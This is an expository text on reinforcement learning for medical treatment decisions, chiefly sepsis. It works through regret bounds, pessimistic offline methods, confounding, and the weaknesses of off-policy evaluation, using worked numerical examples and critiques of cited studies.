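Plaut and colleagues break the symmetry of Heaven or Hell by letting the program ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current state. If the state isn't close enough to any the program has already asked about, it asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it uses a policy learned from earlier answers, and occasionally asks at random to keep learning. The method assumes that what is right for one patient is nearly right for a similar one.

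They measure regret by comparing the total rewards the mentor and the program earn when starting from the same state, so a fatal mistake counts in full. They prove that both the average regret and the share of decisions on which the program asks the mentor go to zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible and there are infinitely many states. This is an advance because earlier results of this kind with a mentor needed a finite number of states.

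The difficulty is how slowly they go to zero. With n features describing a state, the total regret is at most proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring a logarithm. The average is then proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), and halving it takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps:

| Features | Exponent of T in the total regret | Increase in T that halves the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 16 times |
| 2 | 5/6 | 64 times |
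| 10 | 21/22 | 4.2 million times |
| 48 | 97/98 | 3 × 10²⁹ times |

The sepsis task has 48 features, so halving the average takes 2⁹⁸ times as many steps. The algorithm's random questions become rarer at the same rate. Over 376,920 decisions, it would ask the mentor at least 88% of the time, and that share would fall to 50% only with 2⁹⁸ decisions. The bound on the total number of questions also contains the diameter of the set of visited states raised to the power n, the number of features. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, that factor can reach 10⁴⁰.

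Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. Many of the 48 measurements are related, so a shorter description might suffice, but even ten features require millions of times more data. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from an existing set of records could improve the bounds considerably, because the program would not have to ask about every kind of state. Another limitation they list is that the program must measure the similarity of states perfectly.

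In a hospital the mentor would be a doctor, and the guarantee is only that the program will eventually do almost as well as the doctor. The program could meet that guarantee without saving more patients, though it might save the doctor work. The algorithm doesn't use the rewards, so it gets no information about which patients survived. Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn a lot. This agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor, but only in the limit. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, it did better than the mentor.

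### Abstaining

When no mentor is available, a program could decline to act on unfamiliar cases. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a program that either abstains and gets a reward of 0, or applies an existing policy and gets a reward that is at most 1 but can be far below 0. The policy works well for a typical case, and its reward changes only gradually as cases become less typical.

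Some caution is provably necessary, because a program that always acts on its first case can have infinite expected regret if very unusual cases are common enough. But if every case is far from typical, even a cautious program cannot safely find out whether acting would help, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

The algorithm abstains on all cases beyond a certain distance from the typical one. It divides the rest into small groups and acts in each group until the results show that acting does harm. It is therefore still optimistic within that distance, and where acting is harmful, some patients have to suffer the harm before it stops.

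The main term of the regret bound grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) times a power of log T, where T is the number of cases and n is the number of features. With 48 features, and ignoring the logarithm, halving this term's average per case takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many cases. With the logarithm included, the average doesn't begin to fall until T has more than a thousand digits.

For sepsis, abstaining would have to mean leaving the decision to the doctor, with a reward of 0 representing the doctor's usual result, because giving no treatment is often the most dangerous choice. This would be sensible, but the proof covers separate decisions on unrelated cases, not a course of treatment. Liaw and Plaut's model also counts a death as a finite loss, and they acknowledge that no error in it is irreparable for every T, because enough later cases can always make up for it.

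### Prompts on a phone

Regret bounds suit tasks in which a mistake does little harm and the program can try again soon. Liaw and Plaut note that a program can explore without regard to risk as long as the expected loss from any action is limited and errors are recoverable. Zhao's example of an app that prompts people to walk comes close to meeting these conditions.

Suppose the app distinguishes four situations, such as morning or evening and active or inactive, and each time decides whether to send a prompt. The reward is 1 if the person walks within half an hour. Each decision is its own episode, so H = 1, S = 4 and A = 2. For 1,000 users, five decisions a day and 90 days, T is 450,000, and the leading term is

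√(1 × 4 × 2 × 450,000) ≈ 1,900,

or 0.4% of the maximum, compared with 95% for sepsis. The full theorem of Azar and colleagues, with all its constants, is still vacuous at this size. It begins to rule something out after about 66 million decisions, which an app with a million users would pass in two weeks.

The definition of regret matters even here, because people who get frequent prompts may start to ignore later ones, and ordinary regret, which is calculated for each prompt separately, would not include this effect. If the effect wears off after a few days, the app could keep to one pattern of prompts for several weeks at a time and measure policy regret. Some users will delete the app, and the program can't undo that either, but the loss is small enough to accept for the sake of learning.

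## What fixed records can guarantee

No method can learn from patient records whether a dose that no clinician ever gave would work better than the usual one. Suppose the usual treatment saves 80% of patients in the example of the two hospitals with identical records, where the untried dose cures every patient in the first and kills every patient in the second. Because the records are identical, a method must choose the untried dose with the same probability q in both hospitals. Compared with the best policy, it loses 20(1 − q) percentage points of survival in the first hospital and 80q points in the second. The larger loss is smallest at q = 0.2, where both are 16 points. No method can therefore guarantee a suboptimality gap below 16 points in both hospitals, however many patients the records contain.

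Most doctors would prefer q = 0, where the gap could be 20 points but no patient does worse than with the usual treatment. Methods for fixed records generally reflect the same preference.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, give the example of a "clumsy doctor" who always uses one treatment. They split the gap between the learned policy and the best policy into a part that shrinks as records accumulate and a constant part that depends on how often the best policy would lead outside what the records cover. If a tenth of patients need an unrecorded treatment at the first of 18 decisions, each worth up to 1 point, the constant part is 1.8 points out of 18.

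### The coverage ratio

Guarantees about the best policy have to assume that the records contain what that policy would do. The strongest version of this assumption requires every combination of state and action to appear. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, need only the combinations that the best policy would use, and measure their coverage with the ratio

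C⋆ = max over s and a of d⋆(s,a) / d_b(s,a).

d⋆(s,a) is how often the best policy would reach state s and take action a, and d_b(s,a) is how often the records contain that combination. With several decisions, the maximum is over decisions as well as states and actions. C⋆ is 1 if the clinicians follow the best policy, and infinite if the records lack any combination that would occur under the best policy.

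If clinicians gave the best dose to one patient in 200, C⋆ for that single decision is 200. Over a course of treatment, C⋆ can become large even when clinicians usually choose the best dose, because the ratios from each decision multiply. Suppose clinicians choose the best dose 75% of the time, and patients reach a certain state at the eighteenth decision only if every earlier choice was the best one. The ratio for the best dose in that state is then 1/0.75¹⁸, or about 177.

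A hospital cannot in general work out C⋆ from its own records. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) show this with an example in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In a medical version of it, half of all patients survive with the usual treatment, and clinicians give an alternative to one patient in K on average. With K records, there is a 37% chance that no recorded patient received the alternative. C⋆ is K if the alternative is better than the usual treatment and almost exactly 1 if it is worse. A hospital with 20,940 records might therefore be unable to tell whether its C⋆ is about 1 or 20,940.

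The algorithms below run without knowing C⋆, but the hospital doesn't learn how strong its guarantee is. A program could predict its gap by starting from a prior distribution over how untried treatments might work, but for treatments without records, the prediction would only reflect that prior.

### Choosing by the lower confidence bound

Take one state and one decision, with survival worth 1 and death 0. Let N(a) be the number of patients who received treatment a, and r̂(a) the share of them who survived. The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty

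b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

from each r̂(a) and picks the treatment with the highest result, which is its lower confidence bound. A is the number of treatments, and δ is the accepted chance that any estimate is off by more than its penalty. With three treatments and δ = 5%, the rule works like this:

| | Patients | Survived | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1,000 | 60% | 4.9 points | 55.1% |
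| Treatment B | 200 | 65% | 10.9 points | 54.1% |
| Treatment C | 2 | 100% | 109 points | below 0 |

A rule that picks the highest observed survival rate would select C based on two patients, while the pessimistic rule selects A. If B had the same survival rate among 400 patients, its bound would rise to 57.3% and the pessimistic rule would select B.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let r(a) be the true survival rate with treatment a, a⋆ the best treatment and â the one the rule selects. If every estimate is within its penalty,

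r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a⋆) − b(a⋆) ≥ r(a⋆) − 2b(a⋆).

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because the rule preferred â. The gap is therefore at most 2b(a⋆), which depends on how many patients received the best treatment and not on how many received the others. About N/C⋆ of the N patients did. Allowing for chance variation in that number, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the gap by

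2 · √( C⋆ · log(2A/δ) / N ).

This works well only with enough patients. With 25 treatments, keeping 2b(a⋆) down to 5 points takes about 5,500 patients who received the best treatment in that one state. An average sepsis state has roughly 260 recorded decisions. If half of them used the best dose, the guaranteed limit on the gap would be 33 points, and if only 13 did, it would be more than 100.

The same proof works for any other treatment in place of a⋆. If most patients received a certain treatment, the rule is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that treatment, even if a rarely used dose would have been better. This guarantee may be more useful to a hospital than the one for a⋆.

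Ignoring the penalty can lead to a poor choice of treatment even with excellent records. For any number of records from 500 upwards, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which at least 91% of patients received the best treatment, yet choosing the treatment with the highest observed average loses almost 30 points in expectation. This happens because a rarely used treatment can look perfect after one lucky case.

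With records like these, copying the most common treatment does better than either rule. If clinicians give the best treatment to 80% of patients, the chance that some other treatment is more common among 100 patients is less than one in a billion. But to rely on copying, a researcher would have to know already that the most common treatment is best, and would then not need a learning program.

### The rate for several decisions

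For a course of treatment, Li and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from counts and compute the values backwards from the last decision. At each step, they subtract a penalty that grows as the count shrinks, and they replace negative values with 0. UCBVI, the online algorithm behind the regret bounds, adds a bonus at the same point. The pessimistic version has a suboptimality gap of at most about

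√( H³ · S · C⋆ / N ),

where N is the number of patients, H the number of decisions and S the number of states. Each decision can earn between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap is H. "About" again hides constants and logarithms.

Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021) were the first to reach this rate, in *Policy Finetuning*, but their bound has a second term that dominates unless the gap is below H^−2.5. With 18 decisions, that threshold is 0.0007 points out of 18, and reaching it would take data from 8 trillion patients. Li and colleagues proved the rate for every level of accuracy, and proved that no method can improve on it for the hardest problems by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

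The sepsis data have H = 18, S = 750 and N = 20,940:

| C⋆ | Bound on the gap (the maximum is 18) | Patients needed for a bound of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 5.4 million |
| 25 | 72 | 135 million |
| 200 | 204 | 1.1 billion |

With C⋆ = 200, the bound is eleven times the worst possible result. In the first row, the clinicians already follow the best policy, so the program has nothing to improve, but the bound still allows it to lose 80% of the maximum. Even ignoring constants, the bound rules out any result only if N exceeds HSC⋆, which requires C⋆ to be below 1.55 for these records.

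Learning by trial and error would also need 135 million patients, the number in the middle row, because C⋆ in that row equals the number of actions, 25. Xie and colleagues proved that when C⋆ is larger than the number of actions, a program that may experiment freely gains nothing from the records in the worst case. By this measure, 20,940 records with C⋆ = 200 provide about as much information as 2,600 patients on whom a program could try any action. Nobody would allow that experiment, so the comparison only indicates how much information is lost through poor coverage.

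The constants make the guarantee far weaker. The bound proved by Li and colleagues has a factor of 204,800 and a logarithm inside the square root. With 95% confidence and C⋆ = 1, this bound is about 28,000 for the sepsis records, and bringing it below 18 would take 93 billion patients. Their lower bound is just as loose. With C⋆ = 1, it proves only that 63 patients are too few to get within 0.001 points of the best policy. The theory establishes how the required number of patients grows with H, S and C⋆, but doesn't determine the number itself.

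All this assumes a table with one entry per state and treatment. With neural networks, coverage alone is not enough. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, gives a guarantee that also requires Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any function the network can represent must give another function it can represent. Being able to represent the value of one policy is not sufficient, because the program evaluates many policies during training, and errors can accumulate if it cannot represent their values accurately. Nobody can check Bellman completeness for a network trained on sepsis records.

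### Why a vacuous bound does not condemn a policy

A bound of 204 on a scale of 18 is too loose to show whether a policy saves many lives or kills many patients. Like the regret bounds, it describes only the hardest problem of a given size.

Yin and Wang derived a bound that shrinks when clinicians often gave the treatments the best policy would choose and when the next state is predictable. If only survival earns a reward, their argument gives a leading term of √(HSC⋆v/N), where v is the variance of the outcome under the best policy. In the records that Tang and colleagues used, 86.2% of patients survived. The best policy would save at least as many, so v is at most 0.862 × 0.138 = 0.119. With C⋆ = 1, the leading term is then 28 percentage points of survival, compared with 80 under the worst-case rate.

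That is a big improvement, but the clinicians' death rate was 13.8%, so the best policy could beat them by at most 13.8 points. The adaptive bound therefore can't show that a learned policy is better than the clinicians, or even close to them. The bound also has a second term, which is very large if any recorded combination is rare.

*Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on the error in estimating a policy's value that depends very little on the number of decisions, for problems where the total reward is at most 1 and the transition probabilities never change. The bound is about √(1/(N·d)), where d is how often the rarest combination occurs. Even if clinicians had spread their choices evenly over all 18,750 combinations, the bound would be 95 points.

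Experiments are more encouraging. Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on a betting game of up to 100 rounds, won by reaching 50 dollars. The pessimistic version beat the ordinary one at every sample size from 54 to about 22,000, and its gap shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√N, as the theorem predicts. However, they set the constant in the penalty to 0.05, while the proof requires at least 16, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm as tested. The game's data were also evenly spread, unlike hospital data.

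### Conservative Q-learning and minimum counts

Counting works only when states repeat. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, is a pessimistic method for neural networks, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* calls it the gold standard for safety. It adds a term to the training loss:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a) ].

The sum runs over all treatments a′, and a is the treatment in the record. Reducing this term pushes down the values of all treatments, the highest ones most, and pushes the recorded treatment back up. For a single decision and squared-error loss with a factor of one half, one can solve for the result:

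Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − α · ( p(a)/f(a) − 1 ).

Here f(a) is the share of patients in state s who received a, and p(a) is exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum over all treatments. Suppose that 25 treatments have similar survival rates, so that p(a) is about 4%, and that α is 0.01. A treatment that 40% of patients received gains about 1 point of estimated survival. One that 0.4% received loses about 8 points. If nobody received a treatment, nothing pushes its value back up, and in a table it would fall without limit. (A neural network may stop the fall, because it shares its parameters among treatments.)

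CQL's penalty depends on the proportion of patients who received a treatment, whereas the lower confidence bound depends on how many received it. A treatment given to 0.4% of patients appears in four of 1,000 records and 4,000 of a million, but with the same α it loses the same 8 points. CQL with a fixed α therefore keeps pulling the advice towards common practice, even when the evidence for a rare treatment is strong.

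The minimum of five cases in the sepsis studies is a simpler safeguard. It removes untried treatments, but it doesn't discount an estimate based on only five cases. If a treatment's true survival rate is 60%, there is an 8% chance that its first five patients all survive. With ten such treatments in a state, there is a 55% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and a program that picks the highest estimate will choose such a treatment. The cut-off is also abrupt, since a fifth case makes a forbidden treatment eligible for recommendation.

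### What pessimism does to sets and warnings

Replacing estimates with lower bounds changes which treatments look near-equivalent. For treatments A, B and C above, a minimum count of five removes C and leaves B as the best, with an estimate of 65%. A margin of 5% puts the threshold at 61.8%, which excludes A and leaves the doctor no choice. With lower confidence bounds, A is the best at 55.1%, the threshold is 52.3%, and the set contains both A and B. The set is larger because B, which has the better record, had fewer patients, so its lower bound is further below its estimate.

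The larger set doesn't guarantee the margin that Tang and colleagues intended. B's true survival rate could be as high as 75.9% and A's as low as 55.1%, so choosing A might lower a patient's chance of survival by more than 20 percentage points. To guarantee the margin, a treatment's lower bound would have to be at least 95% of the highest upper bound. Neither A nor B comes close, even without C in the comparison. An untried treatment always has an upper bound of 100%, which makes the required lower bound 95%. A program can offer a set of treatments that all have decent evidence, or a set that probably contains the best treatment, but it would need data from far more patients to guarantee that the treatments in a set are nearly equal.

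For a list of treatments to avoid, pessimism can flag a treatment merely because nobody has tried it. Suppose 400 patients received treatment A and 10% survived, while nobody received treatment B. With the same penalty as before, the survival rate is between 2% and 18% for A and between 0 and 100% for B. A warning system based on lower limits flags both as deadly, although there is no evidence against B. One based on upper limits flags only A, but gives no warning about a dose so extreme that no clinician would try it.

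When treatment involves several decisions, the problem also affects earlier ones. If a state has no records for any treatment, the pessimistic algorithm gives it a value of 0, which is the value of a dead-end on a scale where survival is worth 1. Any treatment that tends to lead to such a state then looks dangerous too, so the algorithm ends up warning against departures from usual care. Requiring a minimum number of records leaves a rarely tried treatment with no value, and doctors may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

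### Pessimistic methods on sepsis records

*POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to dynamic treatment regimes, statisticians' term for policies that may use a patient's whole history. The algorithm learns to predict the next state from the history and the treatment. It then computes an upper bound Γ on the error of each prediction, subtracts c · Γ from the reward, and searches for the best policy under the reduced reward.

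With a linear model and K decisions, they proved that the gap shrinks like K²√(log n)/√n as the number of patients n grows, which nearly matches the best possible rate. The proof assumes partial coverage, again only of what the best policy does. The formula leaves out constants that include the coverage ratios, so it can't give a figure for a real hospital. It does imply that the number of patients needed for the same gap grows like K⁴, so going from three decisions to 18 would take about 1,300 times as many.

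In the simulations, whether pessimism helped depended on how often the simulated clinicians chose the better treatment, which was 95%, 75% or 55% of the time. The problems had three decisions and two treatments. At 95%, where the records contain little about the alternative, some penalty was better than none at every sample size. At 55%, small penalties or none worked best, and large ones made results worse, especially with few patients.

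For sepsis, Zhang and colleagues used the first three decisions for each of 16,265 patients from MIMIC-III and rewarded low SOFA scores (a measure of organ failure from 0 to 24). In off-policy evaluation, penalties of c = 5, 10 and 20 beat no penalty, and c = 50 did worse. If the reward is the raw SOFA score, the theorem requires weights of 72, 48 and 24 at the three decisions, mostly well above the 20 that scored best. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing c by cross-validation. This is reasonable in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover a penalty chosen this way, and the choice relies on the same kind of records whose gaps made the penalty necessary.

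Geometric pessimism, the method in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses distances instead of counts. It represents each recorded decision as a point combining the patient's measurements and the treatment, then finds the average distance to the ten nearest points. The 30% of decisions with the smallest average distances receive no penalty. For the rest, the method subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with this distance. It does this once, before training, so it is as fast as implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method it builds on. IQL avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions.

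| | IQL | With geometric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all decisions | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last few decisions | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated value compared with the clinicians' choices | −0.017 | +0.014 |

The paper concludes that the method improves on the clinicians. But the last row comes from the program's own estimated values, and the method uses pessimism because those values contain errors. Agreement near the end is also hard to interpret because the last decisions include those for patients who died.

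The paper's proof also has a gap, because its theorem doesn't apply to the algorithm in the sepsis test. The proof assumes that true values cannot change abruptly between similar patients and doses. It shows that subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance to the nearest record gives a lower limit on the true value. For a recorded decision, this distance is 0, so the proof subtracts nothing. The algorithm instead penalizes recorded decisions that have distant neighbours, and never computes a penalty for unrecorded ones.

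### When doctors act on something nobody records

The theorems also assume that clinicians chose treatments based only on the recorded state and chance. If clinicians also acted on something unrecorded that affects survival, the estimates are wrong no matter how many cases there are.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but half of them look very ill at the bedside. Doctors give those patients a high dose of vasopressor more often, but nobody records how ill they looked.

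| Doctor's impression (unrecorded) | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fairly well | 95 of 100 survive (95%) | 360 of 400 survive (90%) |
| Looks very ill | 240 of 400 survive (60%) | 50 of 100 survive (50%) |
| Both groups, as in the records | 335 of 500 survive (67%) | 410 of 500 survive (82%) |

The high dose is better for both groups. If everyone received it, 77.5% would survive, compared with 70% if everyone received the low dose. But in the records, survival is 15 percentage points higher with the low dose, and values estimated from them with survival as the reward will have the same error.

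Pessimism gives no protection here. Half of the patients received each dose, so C⋆ is only 2. The penalty for each dose is 6.6 points, and the low dose's estimate is still much higher after subtracting it. With a thousand times as many patients, the penalty falls to 0.2 points, and the program chooses the wrong dose with near certainty. The doctors, who used both doses, saved 745 of the 1,000 patients. Giving everyone the low dose would save only 700, although the estimate from the records is 820.

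### Limits on the hidden error

One can limit this error without assuming anything about the doctors or what they saw. Of the 1,000 patients, 335 received the high dose and survived. Nobody knows how the 500 who received the low dose would have done on the high one. If everyone had received the high dose, survival would therefore have been between 33.5%, if all 500 had died, and 83.5%, if all had lived. The same reasoning puts the low dose between 41% and 91%. But the range for the difference in survival between two treatments is always 100 percentage points wide, so it never shows which one is better.

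A sensitivity analysis narrows the limits by assuming that the unrecorded factor had a limited influence on the doctors. Let Γ (unrelated to POLAR's error limit) be the most that this factor can multiply or divide the odds of receiving the high dose. In the example, the odds are 1 to 1 according to the charts, but they are really 4 to 1 for patients who look very ill and 1 to 4 for the others, so the true Γ is 4.

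The calculation uses each patient on the high dose to represent both themselves and similar patients who didn't receive it. If the charts recorded every relevant factor, each patient would count as two. With a hidden factor, each can count as between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ patients, as long as the average stays at two. Giving the most weight to survivors produces the upper limit, and giving it to those who died produces the lower one.

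| Largest influence Γ | Survival, high dose | Survival, low dose | High dose minus low dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 67% | 82% | −15 points |
| 1.5 | 59–73% | 78–85% | −26 to −5 |
| 2 | 51–75% | 73–87% | −36 to +2 |
| 4 | 42–79% | 55–89% | −47 to +24 |
| No limit | 34–84% | 41–91% | −58 to +43 |

The low dose is no longer clearly better once Γ exceeds about 1.8. For vasopressors in septic shock, bedside impressions could surely change a doctor's odds of giving the high dose by that much. Researchers cannot determine Γ from the records. They can compare it with the influence of a recorded factor, for example by checking how much the odds change when they leave out lactate, but a hidden factor may well be stronger than any recorded one.

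A pessimistic program could use the lower limits in this table in place of the usual estimates. It would still pick the low dose in every row, because that dose has the higher lower limit. It does better if it overrides the doctors only when a treatment's lower limit is above 74.5%, the survival rate under current practice, which is a plain count that no hidden factor can distort. With this rule, the program still mistakenly picks the low dose with Γ = 1.5 but leaves the decision to the doctors with Γ = 2 or more. This seems the most sensible use of such limits, though with a realistic Γ the program would rarely recommend a change.

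The limits widen quickly over a course of treatment because each patient's weight in the estimate is a product of one factor per decision. If a hidden influence of strength 1.5 can distort each factor for a rarely chosen treatment up to 1.5-fold, the distortion over 18 decisions can reach 1.5¹⁸, or almost 1,500-fold.

Some records contain a natural experiment that avoids the need for Γ. Suppose the duty rota assigns patients to two doctors more or less at random. One doctor gives the high dose to 60% of patients and the other to 40%, and survival is 1.5 percentage points higher among the first doctor's patients. Dividing 1.5 by 0.20, the difference in high-dose use, gives an estimated benefit of 7.5 percentage points for patients whose dose depended on the doctor. The estimate holds only if the two doctors otherwise treat their patients alike. This is doubtful in intensive care, where a doctor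 who starts vasopressors sooner probably also differs in how much fluid to give and when to start a ventilator.

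## Testing a policy on past records

When a guarantee is too loose to be informative, researchers can test the policy on records kept out of training. Off-policy evaluation estimates how those patients would have done under the new policy, although their doctors followed another. Most claims that a learned policy would help patients depend on such estimates. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested their models in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on past records alone.

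### Estimating the value of a new policy

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and face one decision. Their doctors give each patient treatment B with a probability of 20% and treatment A otherwise. 25 patients happened to receive B, and 22 of them survived. The new policy always gives B.

Importance sampling weights each patient by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the doctors would. If the new policy always chooses B and the doctors choose it with probability 0.2, a patient who received B has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and one who received A has a weight of 0. Ordinary importance sampling adds up the weighted outcomes and divides by the number of patients, while weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights.

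A different approach is to predict the outcome with a model. Suppose a model trained on other patients predicts 80% survival with B. It expected 20 of the 25 patients to survive, and 22 did. The doubly robust estimate starts from the prediction and adds the weighted errors:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 5 × 22 / 100 | 110% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 5 × 22 / 125 | 88% |
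| Outcome model alone | | 80% |
| Doubly robust | 80% + 5 × (22 − 20) / 100 | 90% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 80% + 5 × (22 − 20) / 125 | 88% |

The estimate reaches an impossible 110% because more patients than expected received B. Weighted importance sampling always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, but it is biased in small samples. The doubly robust estimate is so named because it is right on average if either the outcome model or the doctors' probabilities are right. With real records, researchers have to estimate both the model and the probabilities.

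For several decisions, many studies use fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). It repeatedly fits a regression to

Q(s,a) ≈ r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

which is the Bellman equation with the new policy's choice π(s′) in place of the maximum. For the hypothetical patient with two decisions left, the policy of always giving fluid gets its own value of 65, not the best achievable 81. FQE needs no weights, so its estimates don't become erratic when a policy departs from usual practice. But the values of rarely given treatments are then extrapolations, and nothing in the final figure indicates how much of it depends on them.

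Some studies skip this step and report the Q-values learned in training. Those values overstate how well the policy performs, because the policy selects treatments for their high estimates.

### How a few patients come to decide the result

With several decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the ratios at each one:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T),

where π is the new policy, b is the behaviour policy and T is the number of decisions. Suppose a policy recommends one dose at each of 18 decisions, and doctors give that dose 75% of the time. A patient has a weight above zero only if the doctor agreed with the policy every time, which has a probability of 0.75¹⁸, or 0.6%. Of the 20,940 patients in the sepsis study by Tang and colleagues, about 118 would count. If doctors give the recommended dose 40% of the time, the probability is one in 15 million, and almost certainly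 nobody would count.

A policy that gives every treatment some probability avoids weights of zero, but a few patients can still dominate the estimate. Suppose doctors choose between A and B at random, and the new policy chooses A 75% of the time. Each A in a patient's record multiplies that patient's weight by 1.5, and each B halves it. After 18 decisions, the largest possible weight is almost 1,500, and about 5% of the patients account for 72% of the total weight.

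The effective sample size expresses this concentration as a number of patients:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the actual number of patients if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single patient has all the weight. In the last example, it is about 1.8% of the actual number.

A looser measure is the number of usable trajectories, meaning patients whose weight is above zero, but this count can hide the problem entirely. Sun and Tang mixed 10% of the clinicians' behaviour into each learned policy before testing it, so every patient was usable in this sense. But each treatment that differs from the learned policy's recommendation multiplies the patient's weight by 0.1, and six such treatments shrink it by a factor of a million.

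Sun and Tang tested policies on the records of about 2,760 patients and found that the effective sample size depended strongly on the length of a step. For a policy with 1-hour steps, it was 48 when they divided the test records into 1-hour steps and 341 when they used 8-hour steps, because longer steps mean fewer ratios to multiply. In the validation data, the policies with the highest estimated survival, close to 100%, had the smallest effective sample sizes. One policy had an estimated survival of 96.9% in the test data, compared with 94.1% for the clinicians, but its effective sample size was 2.2 patients. To avoid choosing such policies, Sun and Tang set minimum effective sample sizes between 40 and 300. They chose these minimums by hand and acknowledge that this could bias the results.

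Another remedy is to cap the ratios. This makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate no longer measures the policy the researchers want to test.

### Estimates that contradict each other

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a separate network selects the one with the highest estimated value. The network makes two estimates for each treatment and favors treatments on which they roughly agree. The test used 500 patients. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with a discount, so any policy's value must lie between −1 and +1.

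| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −1.50 | +0.40 |
| Estimated clinician behaviour | +0.67 | +0.57 |
| Value-learning network without a language model | −0.52 | +0.65 |
| Language model imitating clinicians | −0.11 | +0.58 |
| Best of eight proposals, no preference for agreement | +1.02 | +0.68 |
| Best of eight proposals, full method | +0.88 | +0.69 |

Two of the doubly robust estimates are impossible, and for three policies the methods disagree about whether the value is positive or negative. The estimate of −0.11 for the language model trained to imitate clinicians corresponds to a survival rate of about 44% after allowing for the discount, although 85% of the patients those clinicians treated survived.

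The researchers present the gain of 0.21 over the clinicians as their main result and note that FQE also shows a gain. But a value of +0.88 corresponds to a death rate of about 2%, which is hard to believe when the actual rate was 15%. FQE implies a smaller gain of about six percentage points of survival. It also underestimates survival under the clinicians by about four points, and theirs is the only policy whose actual survival rate is in the records. The researchers acknowledge that the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from their model of the clinicians, and that the cap changed a large share of the ratios. For the full method, it changed almost half of them.

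Another test of the method used the records of 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing and limited how far any policy could depart from local practice. Within that limit, random doses scored +0.33 by the doubly robust estimate, the same as the clinicians' doses. The full method scored +0.39, but the confidence interval for its advantage included zero.

Luo and colleagues had already found in 2024 that random policies sometimes beat reinforcement learning on the sepsis task, depending on the reward and the method of evaluation. They criticized earlier studies for leaving out simple comparisons, such as random policies and policies that imitate clinicians. Nobody thinks random doses are good treatment, so if a random policy scores higher, the evaluation probably can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. A random baseline takes little work to add, and without one readers can't detect this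 problem.

Studies are also hard to compare because they use different evaluation methods. Luo and colleagues list papers that used weighted importance sampling, several kinds of doubly robust estimate, and direct predictions from a model (the direct method). They define the direct method using values estimated under the clinicians' policy. When treatment involves several decisions, this measures the effect of following the new policy for one decision and then returning to usual care, which may be quite different from the effect of following it throughout.

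### The stroke study

Rhee (2026) examined a case in which the usual tests would have supported a learned policy, in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. The data came from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals. The main analysis used the 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018, by which time new guidelines had made treatment more uniform. The policy chose among six treatments, once soon after admission and once at discharge. Five included drugs that prevent clots (antiplatelet drugs or anticoagulants), with or without statins, and the sixth included none of these drugs. The outcome was the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

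Rhee first compared five families of algorithms on the same reward: conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, a decision transformer and plain imitation of the doctors. None showed an improvement over the doctors. Rhee tried 14 rewards in all, but ran the decisive comparisons only with CQL, so it is unclear whether the other algorithms would show the same pattern.

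Two of the rewards appeared to produce a better policy than the doctors' own. One used the three-month outcome. The other also penalized early deterioration, a clear worsening of symptoms within 72 hours. Rhee then trained a model to forecast each patient's outcome from 743 items that excluded treatment. The forecasts explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. Subtracting them from the reward left only the part of each outcome that was better or worse than expected:

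| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors (FQE) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome minus forecast | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and deterioration, each minus forecast | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome minus forecast | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

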